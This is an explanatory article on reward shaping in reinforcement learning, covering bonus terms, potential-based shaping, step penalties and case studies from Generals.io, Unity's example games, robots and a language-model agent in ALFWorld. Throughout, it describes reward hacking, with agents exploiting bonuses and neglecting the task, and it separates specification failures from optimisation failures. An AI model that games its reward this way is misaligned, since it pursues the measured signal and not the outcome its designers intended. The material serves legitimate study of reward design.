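# Reward shaping for diverse behaviour in reinforcement learning: bonus terms, step penalties and optimal play

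## Rewards, bonus terms and what counts as optimal play

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, using numerical rewards. Researchers use it to train game players and robots. Reward shaping is the practice of adding hand-designed bonuses and penalties to those rewards. Designers use it to make a difficult task easier to learn and to produce a particular style of behaviour, such as aggressive fighting, careful driving or smooth movement. The additions can backfire. Some programs learn to collect the bonus and neglect the task, and others stand still to avoid a penalty.

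In a small invented game, a fighter stands beside a guard at one end of a corridor, four steps from the exit. On each move the fighter can step forward, step back, wait or, when next to the guard, strike. The fighter earns 10 points for reaching the exit, which ends the game, and no points for anything else. In reinforcement learning terms, the fighter is the *agent*, the situation in the game at a given moment is the *state*, and each move is an *action*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and an *episode* is one play of the game from start to finish.

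The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a fighter that walks straight out collects its 10 points on the fourth move, after three steps of delay, for a return of 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. Without discounting, it would earn the same return whether it left at once or after a hundred idle moves. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, illustrates this with an exercise in which a robot earns +1 for escaping from a maze, with no discounting, and shows no improvement at escaping. Elsewhere the chapter gives a maze robot −1 for every step before it escapes, which is a *step penalty*.

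An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return under a stated reward. Walking straight out is optimal under the 10-point reward for leaving, but it may not be under a different reward. To answer a question such as "does the bonus make the agent play worse than optimally?", we must first specify which reward defines "optimally".

Learners approach an optimal policy in small steps, and most are either value-based or policy-gradient learners. A value-based learner estimates the return that follows each action in each state, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. After every move, it shifts its estimate for that action towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action, so the value of a distant reward spreads backwards one state at a time. A policy-gradient learner plays with some randomness and directly adjusts the policy's parameters,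 changing them slightly in whichever direction raises the expected return. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that, for many common types of policy, this process provably ends at a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves, although a quite different policy may earn more.

### Why designers add terms

Most shaped rewards have the same form:

r = r_task + Σ wᵢ rᵢ

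Here r_task is the *task reward*, which measures what the designer ultimately wants, such as winning or reaching the exit. Each rᵢ is an *auxiliary term*, a bonus or penalty for something that happens along the way, and its *weight* wᵢ sets how much it counts. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes the reward as code, trains an agent on it and revises it. Most of the resulting functions are still weighted sums of this form, and the later rounds of revision mainly tune the weights.

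One reason to add reward terms is to speed up learning. The fighter's task reward is a *sparse reward*, meaning that it arrives only at a rare event, here the end of the episode. Random moves will soon find an exit four steps away but will hardly ever find one a hundred steps away. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that a policy which never visits a rewarding state has a gradient of zero, however bad it is. On a chain of states, the chance that random exploration reaches the goal shrinks exponentially with the chain's length. A small bonus for each step towards the exit would give the learner feedback before it gets there.

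The designer wants a bonus of this sort to help the agent learn without changing what it finally does. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats preserving the original objective as a central theme of research on shaping. Bonuses often do alter that objective. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly and never try to win. Potential-based shaping, one family of bonus terms, provably leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

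The other reason is *style*, a particular way of doing the same task. Sutton and Barto describe a robot arm that gets +1 for each object it picks up and places, and a small penalty at every step for jerky motion. In the same chapter, they advise that the reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", since a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might take them and lose the game. The robot's penalty is consistent with this advice because its designer wants smooth motion even where a jerky arm would place just as many objects, whereas the chess designer wants captures only as a means to winning.

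*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani, 2026) applies this division to robots by sorting every reward term into one of two groups. The base reward contains the task and any shaping that helps the robot learn it, and the auxiliary reward describes the desired behaviour, such as low energy use. This separation is useful because a shaping term works if the final policy is the one that the task reward alone would favour, whereas a style term has to change the final policy to have any effect.

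Suppose the designer wants an aggressive fighter in the corridor and adds a style term, a bonus of 1 for each blow that lands, and that the guard stays down after one blow. Striking first and then walking out now returns 1 + 0.9 × 7.29 = 7.56, against 7.29 for walking straight out. The optimal policy is now aggressive but slightly worse at the task, because the blow delays the exit by one move and reduces the task reward's share of the return from 7.29 to 6.56. If the bonus were below 0.729, it would not make up for this loss, and the optimal policy would ignore the guard. When style and task reward conflict in this way, the policies that cannot gain more of one without losing some of the other form a *trade-off curve*, also called the Pareto front.

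The word "shaping" comes from animal training. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* traces its first use to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's article "How to Teach Animals". Skinner's method was to reward successive approximations to a target behaviour. To get a pigeon to swipe at a ball, the trainer at first rewards even a look at the ball, then only movements that come closer to a swipe. An auxiliary term with a fixed weight instead rewards the same behaviour equally throughout training, whether or not the agent has moved on to the task.

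### Specification failure and optimisation failure

If the guard gets up again after every blow, the agent can earn the bonus indefinitely instead of only once. A reward of w on every step has a discounted total of w / (1 − γ), which is 10w when γ is 0.9. The table gives the returns of three policies at two weights.

| Policy | Return from the task reward alone | Full return, bonus of 1 per blow | Full return, bonus of 0.2 per blow |
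|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight out | 7.29 | 7.29 | **7.29** |
| Strike once, then walk out | 6.56 | 7.56 | 6.76 |
| Strike for ever | 0 | **10.00** | 2.00 |

At a bonus of 1, the best policy is to strike forever and never reach the exit. This is a *specification failure*: the best policy under the full reward is bad at the task. Longer training or a better algorithm would only bring the agent to that policy more reliably. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan et al., 2022) uses the term "misweighting" for a reward that covers the right considerations but gets their relative importance wrong. Changing the weight would not be enough in the corridor, because no weight makes "strike once, then walk out" the best policy. The best policy ignores the guard when the bonus is below 0.729 and never leaves when it is above 0.729. The designer would have to change the term itself, for instance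 by rewarding only the first strike.

At a bonus of 0.2, walking straight out is best by a wide margin. The bonus neither makes the optimal policy more aggressive nor harms it. A learner may still end up striking for ever. With the guard standing next to it, it could easily discover the bonus early and come to strike on nearly every move. If it then tries one step forward and one step back, it misses two blows and its return drops from 2 to 1.62. Every small change lowers the return, and only a complete walk to the exit raises it. If the fighter steps forward one time in twenty, four forward steps in a row come up once in 160,000 attempts. This is an *optimisation failure*, meaning that the best policy under the full reward is still good at the task but the learner has settled in a local optimum.

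Such traps can also arise without bonuses and in very simple problems. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example with two states, left and right. Staying on the left incurs a penalty of 1 per period, staying on the right incurs none, and moving between them incurs a penalty of 2. For any discount factor above one half, the best plan is to go right and stay there. Suppose the policy is a single number, the probability of choosing "right" in either state. A learner that starts with a low probability occasionally moves right, for a penalty of 2, and then almost always moves straight back, for another 2. Making fewer trips reduces its total penalty, so gradient steps lead it to stay on the left for good, even though "always right" is one of the policies it could have learned.

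Bhandari and Russo also show that this cannot happen when there are finitely many states and actions, the policy can choose separately in each state, and the starting positions cover the important states. Every point where the gradient method can stop is then a global optimum. The fighter doesn't meet the last condition because it always starts beside the guard. If some episodes began one step from the exit, it could learn the final step first and work backwards. That would fix the problem at a bonus of 0.2, but it wouldn't help with the task at a bonus of 1, because staying earns more reward.

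The two failures can look identical to an observer, because the fighter stands in the corridor hitting a guard in both. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) produces the same ambiguity in a teaching program with a 5 × 5 grid world. The goal gives +10, each step gives −0.1, and two pits end the episode with a reward that is normally −10 but that students can edit. When students set it to +5, the agent starts entering pits because it has explored too little, which is easy to mistake for optimal play. The goal is still the better choice. With γ = 0.95, the discounted return from the starting square is about 4.0 for the nearest pit, four moves away, and 6.38 for the goal, eight moves away. The pit becomes the better choice only when its reward exceeds 7.774, so at +20 entering it is optimal.

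Jueng can settle the matter by computing the optimal policy exactly, because the grid has only 25 squares. Nobody can do that for a commercial video game or a walking robot, so the evidence there has to be indirect. One useful test is to write a bad policy by hand and see how much reward it earns. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports such a test on two tasks, walking and crawling, for a simulated humanoid. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies, one hopping while facing backwards and one rocking in place, earned comparable amounts, so the fault lies in the reward and not in a quirk of the training. The raters were only two of the paper's own authors. Across all the tasks, they agreed less about whether a movement looked natural (a correlation of 0.54) than about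 whether the agent had completed the task (0.83), which suggests that style is harder to score reliably.

The opposite test is to look for a policy that does the task and earns more under the full reward than the trained agent does. If one exists, the agent has not reached the best available return, so its behaviour is not proof of what the reward favours.

Much of the literature uses the term "reward hacking" for either failure. Murphy's survey applies it to misspecified rewards, while Freitag and colleagues apply it to local optima, such as a robot that saves energy by not moving. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) defines it as an update that raises the return under the training reward and lowers the return under the intended one. This definition also covers both failures. Suppose an agent early in training in the corridor, with the bonus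 at 0.2, finds the exit in one episode out of ten and otherwise wanders. If it switches to striking forever, its full return rises and its task return falls to zero, even though the best policy under that same reward is to walk out. The definition helps catch a bad update, but the designer can't use it to decide whether to change the reward or the training.

Goal misgeneralisation is a third problem that falls outside this division. An agent can learn from a perfectly specified reward and still pursue the wrong goal in situations unlike those it trained on, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains.

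## Generals.io: shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The bonus for striking the guard went wrong because the agent could collect it again and again and never had to give anything back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied bonuses that the agent does have to give back. The designer first assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is high for states that look promising. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward on top of the task reward:

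F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a clearly more promising state earns a bonus, and moving back incurs a penalty. Ng and his co-authors proved that adding F does not change the set of optimal policies, for any potential Φ that is zero wherever an episode ends.

### Why the bonus cancels out

A smaller version of the corridor has two squares, A and B, with the exit just beyond B and no guard. The agent starts in A and can step forward to B. From B it can step through the exit for 10 points or step back to A. The discount factor is 0.9.

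Suppose the designer adds a plain bonus of 3 for every step forward. Leaving at once returns 3 + 0.9 × (10 + 3) = 14.7. Pacing between A and B forever earns 3 on every second move, for a total of 3 / (1 − 0.81) = 15.79, so the optimal policy under this reward is never to leave.

If potentials of 0 for A, 3 for B and 0 for the exit replace the bonus, stepping from A to B gives 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7. Stepping back gives 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3, which is discounted to 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7 because it comes one move later. The two rewards cancel, so a lap adds nothing and only the 10 points for leaving make a difference.

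| Policy | Task reward alone | Plain bonus of 3 per forward step | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | **9.00** | 14.70 | **9.00** |
| Pace between A and B for ever | 0 | **15.79** | 0 |

Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a real case of the plain bonus going wrong. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle by rewarding it for driving towards a goal, with no penalty for driving away. The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

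The general proof follows the same pattern. If an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. In a task that never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and the last term vanishes, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. As Klassen notes, near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, so a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return under the task reward also falls 0.1 short under the shaped reward.

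### What the guarantee requires

The potential has to be zero in terminal states because no later move can subtract it. If square A also had a trapdoor that ended the game for no points, and the designer mistakenly gave the trapdoor a potential of 12, jumping in would return 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, more than the 9 for leaving by the exit. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the rule also applies when the training program cuts an episode off at a time limit. A constant step penalty has the same effect as a constant potential on every move except the last, so it narrowly fails this condition.

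Ng and his co-authors also proved that any additive term other than a potential difference makes the wrong policy optimal in some environment. So without further assumptions about the task, only potential differences are sure to preserve the optimal policies. The online chapter *Reward Shaping* calls this result a partial converse, because it relies on an assumption about which transitions between states are possible.

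Under the converse, other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular game. The bonus of 0.2 per blow in the original corridor was not potential-based, but walking straight out remained the best policy because the exit was only four steps away. If it were twenty steps away, walking out would return 10 × 0.9¹⁹ = 1.35, while striking for ever would still return 2. A potential-based bonus is safe without this calculation, but a designer who knows the game well enough to do it can safely use other kinds.

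The theorem concerns only which policies are best, so a potential can still be useless for learning or even slow it down. The ideal potential of a state is the best return obtainable from it, which in the two-square corridor is 9 for A and 10 for B. Both correct moves then have a shaped reward of 0, while stepping back gives 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9, so the agent can recognise a mistake without waiting for the episode to end. Even this potential may not be enough. When Müller and Kudenko tried it on a 25 × 25 grid with a value-based learner, the outcome depended on the learner's initial estimates. It learned quickly with initial estimates of 0, but with −1 or 1 it had not converged after 100,000 training steps. If the estimates start too high, the agent tries every alternative before it settles on the right move, and if they start too low, it sticks with whichever poor move it happens to try first.

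### Two agents for the same game

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand across a grid and try to capture each other's base, called the general. Each player sees only the squares next to their own territory. Land and castles produce new army units at regular intervals, but a player must first use up 40 to 50 units to capture a castle. The task reward is sparse, since players receive only +1 for winning or −1 for losing, after hundreds of moves.

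The 1999 theorem covers a single agent, as Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) note, whereas this game has two players. The cancellation still holds for any sequence of states, no matter which player caused them, so the best reply to any given opponent stays the same.

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, built an agent called zero v3. It first learned to imitate human players from 16,320 recorded games and then improved through self-play, which means training against copies or earlier versions of itself. Its potential compared the two players' holdings:

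Φ = 0.3 × land + 0.3 × army + 0.4 × castles

Each of the three quantities is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's total to the opponent's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Because of the logarithm, having twice as much land as the opponent helps the agent's score as much as having half as much hurts it.

Without shaping, the agent soon became over-aggressive. It spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking, and experienced players who defended well could hold it off. The shaped agent built up its holdings, avoided unnecessary risks, and won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the unshaped one.

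This looks like an optimisation failure. Generals.io is symmetric between the two players, so a policy that is optimal against every possible opponent should lose at most half its games to any of them. The unshaped agent lost far more than half, so the aggressive policy it had learned was not the best one under the win/loss reward.

The 71.9% head-to-head result probably overstates how much stronger the shaped agent was in general. Against a third agent, which had only imitated humans, the shaped agent won 73.6% of games and the unshaped one 68.8%. Much of the head-to-head margin may come from the shaped agent's skill at exploiting a particular weakness. The guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged may also not hold, because the published formula makes no exception for finished games. If the program follows the formula literally, the last potential stays in the return, so the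 agent gets more reward for winning with a large material lead than for winning narrowly.

A year later, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, dropped both the human data and the shaping. They trained a new agent on the win/loss reward alone for seven days on four graphics processors. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month run on the public server and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also won 22 of 23 games against zero v3, losing the other to a connection failure.

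The new agent still needed help with the sparse reward, because an untrained player almost never finds a base 17 or more steps away by chance. The researchers began training with the two bases only 2 to 6 steps apart and widened the gap in five stages. This is the remedy suggested earlier for the corridor, and it does not change the reward.

The two agents differ in network, training method and computing power as well as in reward, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of shaping. To isolate it, Straka and colleagues ran a separate experiment with eight smaller training runs. Four used the win/loss reward, and four added a potential based on land and army, correctly set to zero at the end of each game. A 10% lead in land raised this potential by about 0.11, compared with 1 point for winning. All eight runs used the gradually widening gap between bases.

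The researchers compared the runs by Elo rating, a system devised for chess. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players each expect 50%, a lead of 90 points corresponds to 63%, and a lead of 150 to 70%. By the same formula, zero v3's 71.9% is worth about 163 points.

The shaped runs were slightly behind on average for the first 1,500 rounds of training. After 24 hours, or about 5,000 rounds, they led by 150 points on average, and after 48 hours by about 90. Each shaped run was paired with an unshaped run that used the same random seed. At 48 hours, two pairs were nearly level, with differences of +2 and −1 points, while the shaped runs in the other two still led by 152 and 219.

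Shaping clearly sped up learning in this experiment, but its effect on final strength is less certain. Its average advantage shrank during training, which fits the theorem that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged. However, two of the four unshaped runs had not caught up when the experiment stopped. The superhuman agent trained on roughly ten times as many game turns as these runs, and Straka and colleagues expect the advantage of shaping to shrink further at that scale. They did not train a shaped agent for that long, so how its final strength would compare is unknown. They did show that the win/loss reward is enough to reach superhuman play when computing power is plentiful. For a team with only one processor and a day for training, the 150-point gain from shaping is substantial.

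### Why a style bonus has to give up the guarantee

The guarantee is a drawback for a designer who wants a particular style of play. Potential-based shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it cannot make an aggressive policy optimal if a cautious one earns more under the task reward.

In the fighter and guard example, suppose the guard stays down after one blow, and the designer gives a potential of 5 to every state in which the guard is down, except the exit, which has 0. The blow earns an immediate bonus of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Each of the next three steps then adds a reward of −0.5, and the step through the exit adds −5. After discounting, these penalties total exactly 4.5 and cancel the bonus, so striking first still returns 6.56 and walking straight out still returns 7.29.

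Shaping can still influence the style an agent learns. The shaped version of zero v3 played more patiently than the unshaped one, although both were meant to have the same optimal policies. Neither agent had reached an optimal policy, and shaping affected which suboptimal policy each learned. A designer can't rely on such a difference to last, because further training may remove it.

The influence can be permanent when several policies tie for the best return. Without discounting, a fighter earns the same 10 points whether it strikes the guard before leaving or leaves at once. A potential does not break this tie, but it may determine which policy the learner finds first, and the learner then gains nothing by switching to the other.

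Several extensions of potential-based shaping allow more flexible bonuses. One attaches potentials to actions as well as states, so that the designer could favour striking over walking. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) explains that the value the agent learns for each action is then too low by that action's potential. To stay optimal, the agent has to add the potential back whenever it chooses a move, which cancels the preference for striking. If the designer leaves out this correction, the preference can survive, but the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

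The classical guarantee covers only fixed potentials, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* emphasises, but later work extended it to potentials that change during training. The shaping rewards still cancel if the agent gives back on leaving a state exactly the potential it received on arriving there.

Behboudian and colleagues examined a method that uses this idea to turn any advice, such as "+1 for moving right or down", into a changing potential over states and actions. They found an error in its inventors' proof that it preserved the optimal policy, and showed that bad advice could leave the agent with a worse policy. When they corrected the method, good advice no longer sped up learning. Their own alternative adds the advice directly and fades it out during training. This preserves the optimal policy, but by the end of training nothing rewards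 the advised behaviour, so fading is a poor way to maintain a style that lowers task reward.

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced a method that lets the total bonus depend on what the agent does, which potential-based methods rule out. The agent keeps separate estimates of the future task reward and the future bonus. The method reduces a bonus just enough to stop it from making an inferior action look better than a good one, and raises a bonus that would make a good action look inferior.

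They tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, using a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. One earlier potential-based method, which subtracts all the bonuses at the end of the episode, never scored a point. Discounting makes that final penalty enormous. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 on the first move takes a penalty of about 23,000 a thousand moves later. The best version of the new method scored significantly higher than the uncorrected exploration bonus. However, the new method is no more useful for style, because it is designed to keep all the task-optimal actions equally good and so removes even a bonus that would only break a tie.

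Potential-based shaping is most valuable when the advice is meant to help with the task but may be wrong. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) had an AI model judge which of two images from a simulated robot task was closer to a goal described in words. They trained a potential function on these judgements. On a button-pressing task, the model was right only 59% of the time, but the robot learned faster than with a hand-written reward. Using the judgements as a direct reward instead, added to the reward for success, interfered with learning on that task and two others. In a door-opening test, they replaced the model with a simulated judge that was always wrong. The robot learned more slowly at first but still learned the task.

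Potential-based shaping would also prevent a request for style from changing the best policy. If the description said to open the door gently, and the task reward didn't depend on gentleness, the shaping rewards for gentleness would cancel out over the episode, as they would for any other advice.

A designer who wants a style to be optimal therefore needs a term that does not cancel. Such a term need not reduce task performance. In the undiscounted corridor, where the guard stays down and both policies earn 10 points, a bonus of 0.01 for the blow makes striking first the only optimal policy. This breaks the guarantee, since walking straight out is no longer optimal, but the fighter still collects its full 10 points. When the style lowers task reward, the bonus must be large enough to outweigh the loss, and a bonus that large can lead the agent to abandon the task, as style bonuses did in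 the video game *Roller Champions*.

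## Unity's example games: a small cost for every step

A step penalty is about the simplest auxiliary reward term that does not cancel out. The agent receives the same small negative reward at every time step, whatever it does, until the episode ends. Designers use it to make agents finish quickly and to stop them from idling.

Unity, the company behind a widely used game engine, offers a toolkit called ML-Agents for training game characters by reinforcement learning. Unity's *Example Learning Environments* lists the rewards for 17 small games, and ten of them charge for time in some form. Several entries use the name "existential penalty", since the agent pays merely for existing. The size of the penalty varies widely:

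| Game | Task | Step penalty | Reward for success | Steps that use up the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Walk to the better of two goals | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Push Block | Push a block to a goal | 0.0025 | 1 | 400 |
| Strikers vs. Goalie | Score (strikers only) | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Wall Jump | Get over a wall to a goal | 0.0005 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Hallway | Find a block and go to the goal of the same colour | 0.0003 | 1 | 3,333 |

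In Hallway, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the correct goal and -0.1 for the wrong one, so guessing between the two earns 0.45 on average. Looking at the block first can add up to 0.55. With a penalty of 0.0003 per step, the agent could spend about 1,800 extra steps looking before guessing became the better choice, so the penalty discourages dawdling without pushing the agent to guess.

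Basic is small enough to work out in full. The agent moves left or right along a line that has a poor goal worth 0.1 and a good goal worth 1. Unity gives a benchmark score of 0.93, which implies that the good goal is seven steps away, since 1 − 7 × 0.01 = 0.93. Suppose that the poor goal is three steps away. Without discounting, a step penalty of c gives these returns:

- good goal: 1 − 7c
- poor goal: 0.1 − 3c

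The poor goal returns more than the good one once the step penalty c exceeds 0.9 / 4 = 0.225. Above that level, choosing the poor goal is optimal under the full reward, so an agent that does so reveals a specification failure. At Unity's penalty of 0.01, the poor goal returns 0.07 and the good one 0.93, so an agent that keeps choosing the poor goal has not learned the game. Even if the poor goal were right next to the start, the penalty would have to exceed 0.15, fifteen times Unity's value, to make that goal optimal.

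### What a constant penalty changes

A step penalty can change which policy is best only when the agent can influence when the episode ends. If every episode has the same length, the penalty lowers every policy's total reward by the same amount.

Potential-based shaping gives an exact account of the effect. Let every state have the same potential, Φ = c / (1 − γ), except that the potential is zero once the episode is over. Every move but the last then earns

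γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = −c

which is exactly the step penalty. The last move earns 0 − Φ = −c / (1 − γ), whereas the step penalty charges only c for it. The difference is

c / (1 − γ) − c = γc / (1 − γ)

A step penalty of c is therefore the same as potential-based shaping, which does not change the best policy, plus a bonus of γc / (1 − γ) for ending the episode.

In the corridor with the guard, where γ is 0.9, a step penalty of 0.5 has the same effect on the ranking of policies as a bonus of 4.5 for ending the game. If the exit is the only way to end the game, that bonus is the same as raising the reward for leaving from 10 to 14.5.

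A step penalty can be enough to repair a bad reward. When each hit earned 1 point and the guard always got up again, the best policy was to hit the guard forever. A penalty of 0.5 per step lowers the return for hitting forever from 10 to 5.00, and the return for walking straight out from 7.29 to 5.57, so leaving becomes the best policy. Any penalty above 0.413 has the same effect.

The same penalty does little to change a fighter that has already settled into striking, because each step is penalised equally whether the fighter strikes or tries a step forward and back. The fighter reduces its total penalty only if it walks all the way to the exit. A step penalty can therefore fix a specification failure without fixing the optimisation failure.

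Any move that ends the episode, good or bad, also gets the ending bonus. If the step penalty is too high, an agent can therefore get more reward by failing quickly than by continuing, as happened with the wolf in the next section.

### How discounting differs

Discounting also makes agents hurry, but only when they expect a reward. A fighter that knows the way out loses 0.73 by waiting one move, while one that expects no reward loses nothing. A step penalty subtracts 0.5 from both for the wait.

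Discounting encourages an agent to delay the penalties it expects. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot to be at a target by the end of a six-second episode. The robot earned a reward for being there only in the last second, but it received penalties for effort and rough movement throughout, and these were larger when it walked. Because discounting reduced the weight of later penalties, the robot learned to wait and then sprint to the target at the last moment.

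Rudin and colleagues added a small penalty for each step on which the robot was nearly stationary and more than half a metre from the target. A constant step penalty would not have helped, because an episode lasted six seconds whether the robot set off early or late.

### Two ways to charge for time in football

In Strikers vs. Goalie, two strikers play against one goalkeeper. A goal adds 1 to the strikers' reward and subtracts 1 from the goalkeeper's. Every step subtracts 0.001 from the strikers' reward and adds 0.001 to the goalkeeper's, which gives the strikers a reason to attack quickly and the goalkeeper a reason to prevent a goal for as long as possible.

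The step term mostly strengthens roles that already exist, because the reward for a goal sets the two sides against each other. With γ = 0.99, the strikers' penalty amounts to a bonus of 0.099 for ending the game, and the goalkeeper's per-step reward amounts to a penalty of the same size. The step term therefore increases the effect of a goal on each side's return by about a tenth.

Soccer Twos, a game between two teams of two with identical roles, penalises time differently. In a version of the source code that Ervin Teng merged, a match lasts at most 3,000 updates, and each update adds 1/3,000 to a running total. The program deducts that total from a player's reward only when the player's team scores. A goal halfway through gives the scorers a reward of 0.5, and a goal at the very end gives them almost nothing. Conceding a goal gives a reward of −1 at any time.

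The table compares this scheme with an ordinary step penalty of the same size, without discounting.

| Outcome for a team | Ordinary step penalty | Soccer Twos |
|---|---|---|
| Scores halfway through | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No goal in the whole match | −1 | 0 |
| Concedes at once | −1 | −1 |
| Concedes halfway through | −1.5 | −1 |

A team that expects to score has the same reason to hurry under both schemes, but the incentives differ for a team under pressure. With the ordinary penalty, a goalless match is as bad as conceding at kick-off, and defending for half the match before conceding is worse than either, so the weaker team would have little reason to defend. In Soccer Twos, holding out for a draw is a full point better than conceding at any time. The drawback is that two teams that have not yet learned to score lose nothing by standing still.

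### Evidence that penalties prevent stalling

The oldest evidence concerns value-based learners searching for a goal they have never seen. Earlier researchers had concluded that a learner starting with no knowledge could need a number of moves that grows exponentially with the problem's size. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved that the problem becomes tractable if every action carries a penalty, or if the designer changes the learner's initial estimates.

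For example, suppose an agent is in a corridor of 20 squares, where one action moves it forward and the other sends it back to the start. If only the exit gives a reward and all estimates start at zero, they stay at zero and the agent chooses at random until it first gets out. That requires 20 forward moves in a row, which takes about 2.1 million moves on average.

If each move gives a reward of −1, the estimate for an action drops as soon as the agent tries it, and the agent turns to actions that still look better. Without discounting, a learner that replaces each old estimate with the new one gets out within 650 moves. This is because each move lowers the sum of the estimates by about 1 on average, and no estimate can fall below the true total reward for getting out by that route. Those true totals add up to −630.

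The penalty works here because an estimate of zero is too optimistic when every move is penalised, so the learner tries the alternatives, as it did in Müller and Kudenko's grid. A policy-gradient learner without such estimates gets no comparable help. If all its episodes run to the time limit, they receive the same total penalty, so it can't learn from the penalty how to improve.

Finding the goal by chance therefore matters a great deal in robotics. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave robots only a reward of −1 per step until they reached a target. On a simulated two-jointed arm, they compared this with a guiding reward that penalised the arm on every step for its distance from the target and gave it 1 for each step on the target. They trained 30 agents with each reward, for both a large and a small target.

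Agents trained with the guiding reward learned faster, but those trained with the step penalty performed better in the end. They reached the large target about three times as fast and the small one about twice as fast. On the small target, they also earned more of the guiding reward than the agents trained on it. This was an optimisation failure, because the agents trained on the guiding reward had missed a policy that would have earned them more of it.

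The step penalty may not fully explain the better results. Episodes with the penalty ended when the arm came to rest at the target, while those with the guiding reward always lasted 1,000 steps, so the agents' training conditions differed as well as their rewards. In the same comparison on two real robot arms, the agents trained with the step penalty were only slightly faster, although they also stayed on the target longer.

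Vasan and colleagues also made sure that an agent could not avoid the penalty by running out of time. When an attempt timed out, the arm moved to a new starting position, received an extra penalty for the reset and continued towards the same target. With a penalty of 1 per step, a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an agent that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −385.

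Whether the agents learned depended on how often the untrained policy hit the target by chance. Vasan and colleagues treated ten hits in 20,000 steps as enough and adjusted the time limit to reach that number. On one real arm, an untrained policy averaged about 8 hits with a 30-second limit and 13 with a 6-second limit, because shorter attempts gave it less time to get stuck in unhelpful positions. With suitable limits, four robots learned to reach targets using camera images, each with one to four and a half hours of experience.

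### Charging only for repetition

Under a constant penalty, an agent that is stuck loses as much as one that is searching if both run out of time. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) penalised only steps that revealed nothing new. They trained a small language model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which the agent issues commands, reads the results and has at most 50 steps. Whenever a result repeated text from earlier in the episode, the agent received a penalty equal to 1/40 of the reward for success.

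Every impossible command in ALFWorld produces the same reply, "Nothing happens," so the first one in an episode carries no penalty, but each later one does. This lets the agent experiment while discouraging it from repeatedly trying impossible commands.

Dupty and colleagues trained one agent with the penalty and one without, using the same model, settings and training tasks. In one test, the agents had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. Both picked up the mug. The unpenalised agent went back to the sink and kept issuing the command to go there after it had arrived. Of its 50 steps, 31 produced the response "Nothing happens." The penalised agent went to the fridge and finished the task in eight steps.

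The difference held across 128 test episodes in familiar rooms and 128 in unfamiliar ones:

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success, familiar rooms | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Success, unfamiliar rooms | 34.4% | 52.3% |
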